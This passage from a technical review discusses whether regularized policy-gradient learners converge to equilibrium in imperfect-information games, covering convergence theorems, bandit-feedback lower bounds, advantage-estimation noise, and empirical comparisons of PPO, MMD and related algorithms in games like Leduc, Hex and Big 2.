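A gradient method could still get stuck, because the payoff of a sequential game is not concave in the action probabilities. It is linear in the sequence form, however, and the regularizer makes it strongly concave there. Let $f$ be a player's regularized loss against the current opponent. Leaving out the constraints on the policy, the chain rule gives

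$$f(\pi) - \min f \le \frac{L^2}{2\kappa}\, \lVert \nabla f(\pi) \rVert^2,$$

where $\kappa$ measures the curvature that the regularizer supplies and $L$ measures how much the policy can change when its sequence form changes slightly. A player with a small gradient must therefore be close to a best response, and no bad resting points exist.

The reach weighting enters through $L$, which becomes infinite if the player stops playing towards $s$. Reg-CFR solved this problem with minimum probabilities. To prevent it here, each player picks one of their own information states at random with probability $\gamma$ before every game. If they do, they play the actions that lead towards that state and then return to the normal policy. In Leduc, with 468 information states per player and $\gamma = 0.1$, the player's own reach probability is then at least about 0.0002 for every state. The proof never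 adds up regrets over rounds, so it avoids the invalid division of 2018.

For any accuracy $\epsilon$ chosen in advance, the number of iterations and the number of sampled hands per iteration are polynomial in $1/\epsilon$, $1/\gamma$, the inverse of the smallest allowed action probability, the number of actions, and $2^D$, where $D$ is the depth of the game. The main statements give no exponents, so we can't use them to estimate either number for a game like Leduc. For the softmax and natural-gradient versions, the guarantee holds in expectation.

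Of these theorems, the softmax version comes closest to describing the 2018 actor-critics. It keeps the factor $\pi(a)$ that Neural Replicator Dynamics removes, but this factor doesn't prevent convergence because every action keeps a minimum probability. The theorem makes it more plausible that entropy caused the 2018 convergence. However, the 2018 learners used neural networks and had neither the coin toss nor unequal step sizes. Their entropy bonus also applied to each decision separately.

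Kalogiannis and Farina tested the natural-gradient version in Leduc and three other small games, where its exploitability fell and compared well with CFR's and MMD's. Some variants reduced $\eta$ during the run or used a moving reference policy, which the theorems do not cover.

### What learning from sampled play costs

A player who sees only the results of their own hands learns much more slowly than one who knows the exact payoffs. *Learning Imperfect Information Extensive-form Games with Last-iterate Convergence under Bandit Feedback* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proves that in sequential games the current policy can approach equilibrium at a rate of $k^{-1/8}$ after $k$ games, up to logarithmic factors. Halving this bound takes 256 times as many games.

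Some of the cost is unavoidable even in matrix games. *The Harder Path* demonstrates this with a game in which the row player's probability of losing is

$$\begin{pmatrix} \tfrac23 - \varepsilon & \tfrac13 + \varepsilon \\ \tfrac13 & \tfrac23 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The column player's equilibrium policy is 50–50 whatever $\varepsilon$ is, but the row player's gives the first action probability 58.8% if $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and 43.5% if $\varepsilon = -0.05$. The row player therefore has to find out the sign of $\varepsilon$. But once the column player has converged to 50–50, both of the row player's actions lose exactly half the time in either case, so the row player cannot learn the sign from the results.

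If the column player is off by $d$, the sign of $\varepsilon$ shifts the row player's losses by only $2d\varepsilon$ in either direction, and detecting a shift of that size takes on the order of $1/(d\varepsilon)^2$ games. Suppose NashConv must fall as $t^{-c}$. Then $d$ can be at most about $t^{-c}$, and after $T$ games the row player must be able to detect values of $\varepsilon$ as small as $T^{-c}$. The information collected by then is on the order of $T \cdot T^{-2c} \cdot T^{-2c} = T^{1-4c}$, which goes to zero as $T$ grows if $c$ is greater than 1/4.

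Players can do somewhat better on average by exploring rarely but far from equilibrium. If they explore this way with probability $p$, they collect about $pT$ informative games and reduce their error to about $1/\sqrt{pT}$. Setting this equal to the expected loss from exploring, which is about $p$, gives the rate of $T^{-1/3}$ for expected NashConv mentioned earlier. Under a root-mean-square measure, which weights rare bad rounds more heavily, the loss from exploring is about $\sqrt p$, and the same balance gives $T^{-1/4}$.

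Of the first two methods to reach $T^{-1/4}$, one needed a random number shared by both players, and the other had to be given the length of the run in advance. *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that needs neither and matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, with high probability and in every round.

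Their method replaces entropy with the log-barrier penalty $-\sum_a \log \pi(a)$. To estimate an action's payoff from sampled play, learners divide the observed payoff by the action's probability, which produces huge estimates for rare actions. An entropy-based update turns these into large relative changes in probability. The log-barrier update multiplies the estimate by the action's probability, which cancels the division, so a single game changes each probability by only a small percentage.

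The same rate holds in sequential games and improves on the $k^{-1/8}$ rate of Zhao and colleagues, but each update has to process the whole game tree. The constants are large. The bound contains a factor of twice the number of actions at all information states, which is 2,184 in Leduc. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the bound is not useful until after more than 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> hands.

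The lower bound assumes that players cannot see each other's actions and must play well in every round. Neither restriction is natural in self-play. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) notes that a self-play program can record both players' actions. Hait and colleagues use such records to recover the faster $t^{-1/2}$ rate in matrix games. Their method changes its policy only about $\log t$ times in $t$ rounds, each time by solving an estimate of the whole game, so it has little in common with a policy-gradient learner.

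Policy-gradient learners have another source of noise. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, studied the standard way of estimating advantages in proximal policy optimization (PPO), which follows a sampled game forward, so the estimate depends on which later actions happen to be sampled. In matching pennies at equilibrium, both of player 1's actions have an advantage of zero, but the estimate from a full game is +1 or −1, depending on player 2's action. This noise remains even if the critic is exact. It fades in single-player problems as the policy becomes deterministic, but it persists at a mixed equilibrium and keeps perturbing the policy of a learner with a fixed step size.

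Fan and Farina average over the possible later actions instead, using a critic that sees both players' hidden information during training. In matching pennies with an exact critic, their estimate is zero. In games small enough to measure exploitability exactly, this lowered it by more than 15% compared with tuned alternatives.

### Seven algorithms in five large games

The largest test of neural policy-gradient methods is *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, by Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues. They wrote software that computes exact exploitability in five games with 6 to 27 million information states, about 6,000 to 29,000 times as many as Leduc. One is liar's dice with two five-sided dice per player. The others are two versions each of tic-tac-toe and 3-by-3 Hex, with the opponent's moves hidden. A player who tries an occupied cell chooses again in one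 version and loses the turn in the other, called "abrupt".

They compared seven algorithms. PPO, phasic policy gradient (PPG, a variant of PPO) and MMD are generic policy-gradient methods. The other four adapt ideas from game theory. The paper reports final exploitability without listing which iterate it scored for each algorithm, but the design of each algorithm largely settles the question:

| Algorithm | Based on | Policy scored |
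|---|---|---|
| PPO, PPG, MMD | Policy gradient | Current network |
| R-NaD | Policy gradient with resets | Network at the end of training |
| NFSP | Fictitious play | Network trained on the average policy |
| PSRO | Best responses to mixtures of earlier policies | Mixture of stored networks |
| ESCHER | CFR | Network trained on the average policy |

The team first tuned each of the 35 pairs of game and algorithm by trying 50 random settings with three seeds each, for a total of 5,250 runs. They then reran each pair's five best settings with ten new seeds, adding 1,750 runs. The new seeds matter because a setting can rank first in a search by luck. Every run lasted 10 million steps and used a network with three layers of 512 units.

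PPO, PPG and MMD did best, with about equal results. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. ESCHER was never competitive. PSRO found an equilibrium in some runs of the ordinary hidden-move Hex but did poorly elsewhere. In the abrupt version, at least half of its tuning settings ended with an exploitability of 1. So the current policies of simple learners were less exploitable than the averages and mixtures whose tabular forms have convergence theorems. Rudolph and colleagues caution that they tested only one version of each approach and that longer training or different settings might change the ranking.

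The winners were still far from equilibrium compared with tabular methods. The paper shows its main results as plots, but a separate check of the MMD code gives about 0.14 in hidden-move tic-tac-toe and about 0.20 in abrupt Hex. Discounted CFR, a tabular method, reached 0.0004 and 0.0010 after 512 iterations.

### Which entropy weights worked

For the three policy-gradient methods, the search drew the entropy weight from seven values between 0.00625 and 0.4. Exploitability varied greatly with the weight. Weights between 0.05 and 0.2 gave the best average results, and low weights did worse on average. Common software libraries default to weights between 0 and 0.01, which may explain why earlier studies found PPO to be a weak baseline.

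The search never tried an entropy weight of zero, so these runs cannot show whether the learners would have cycled without entropy. They also cannot show whether any benefit from entropy came from damping cycles or from better exploration. The weight is hard to compare with $\eta$ in the theorems because the learners rescaled the advantages in each batch to a standard deviation of 1. In the original units, a weight of 0.05 is therefore 0.05 times the standard deviation of the batch's estimated advantages, which changes during training. The reward scaling of 2018 causes a similar complication.

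In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, Patwa (2026) trained PPO with three entropy weights, including zero, for 320,000 games each. Big 2 is a card game in which four players start with 13 cards each and try to be the first to get rid of them. Each trained policy then played 1,000 games against each of three kinds of fixed opponent. Four equal players would each win 25% of the time.

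| Entropy weight | Wins against random players | Wins against a greedy rule | Wins against a stronger rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.4% | 58.2% | 37.1% |
| 0.05 | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| 0.10 | 87.0% | 60.3% | 39.7% |

Without the entropy term, the policy grew steadily more deterministic and often gave one action a probability above 90%, even in unclear positions. An entropy weight of 0.05 did best against all three opponents. Against the stronger rule, its lead over a weight of zero is about three standard errors, counting only chance variation in the 1,000 games. But each weight had only one training run, so differences between runs could explain part of the lead.

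These results measure playing strength, not distance from equilibrium, and in a four-player game even an exact equilibrium policy guarantees its player nothing against the other three. When Patwa trained PPO against a mixture of its earlier versions, its win rate against the stronger rule was 40.6%, slightly below the 43.5% from training against the current version. This is indirect evidence against cycling, because practice against old policies should have helped a learner that was cycling.

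### Does a low final score mean that the policy has converged?

A policy can keep changing forever while its exploitability stays low. If two players of matching pennies start at 52% and 50% heads and follow the replicator dynamics, their policies circle the equilibrium forever with a NashConv between 0.04 and 0.06. Policies can change even more in a large game. In the ordinary hidden-move Hex of Rudolph and colleagues, the first player has a strategy that always wins. Once the first player has found it, every policy of the second player is equally good, so the second player's policy can change completely while exploitability stays at zero.

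The reverse also happens. A learner with a fixed entropy weight can converge to a regularized equilibrium that an opponent could exploit.

In the five large games, the policies had probably not converged in either sense. Preliminary runs suggested that exploitability kept falling for all seven algorithms after 10 million steps. The three policy-gradient methods also reduced their learning rate during training, so, as with the 2018 learners, a slowdown near the end would not be evidence of convergence.

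The evidence counts against large cycles. The paper plots exploitability throughout training, and the best settings gave similar results when rerun with ten new seeds. If those runs had been cycling widely, they would have ended at different points in their cycles, with very different scores. Slow drift and small cycles remain possible.

Detecting those would require measuring the policy's movement directly. A researcher could continue a finished run at a constant learning rate, save the network at intervals, and compute the KL divergence between successive versions at information states drawn from actual play. Comparing each version with a much earlier one would help distinguish steady drift from fluctuation around a fixed point. Exact exploitability takes under two minutes to compute in these games, so the same run could track exploitability too.
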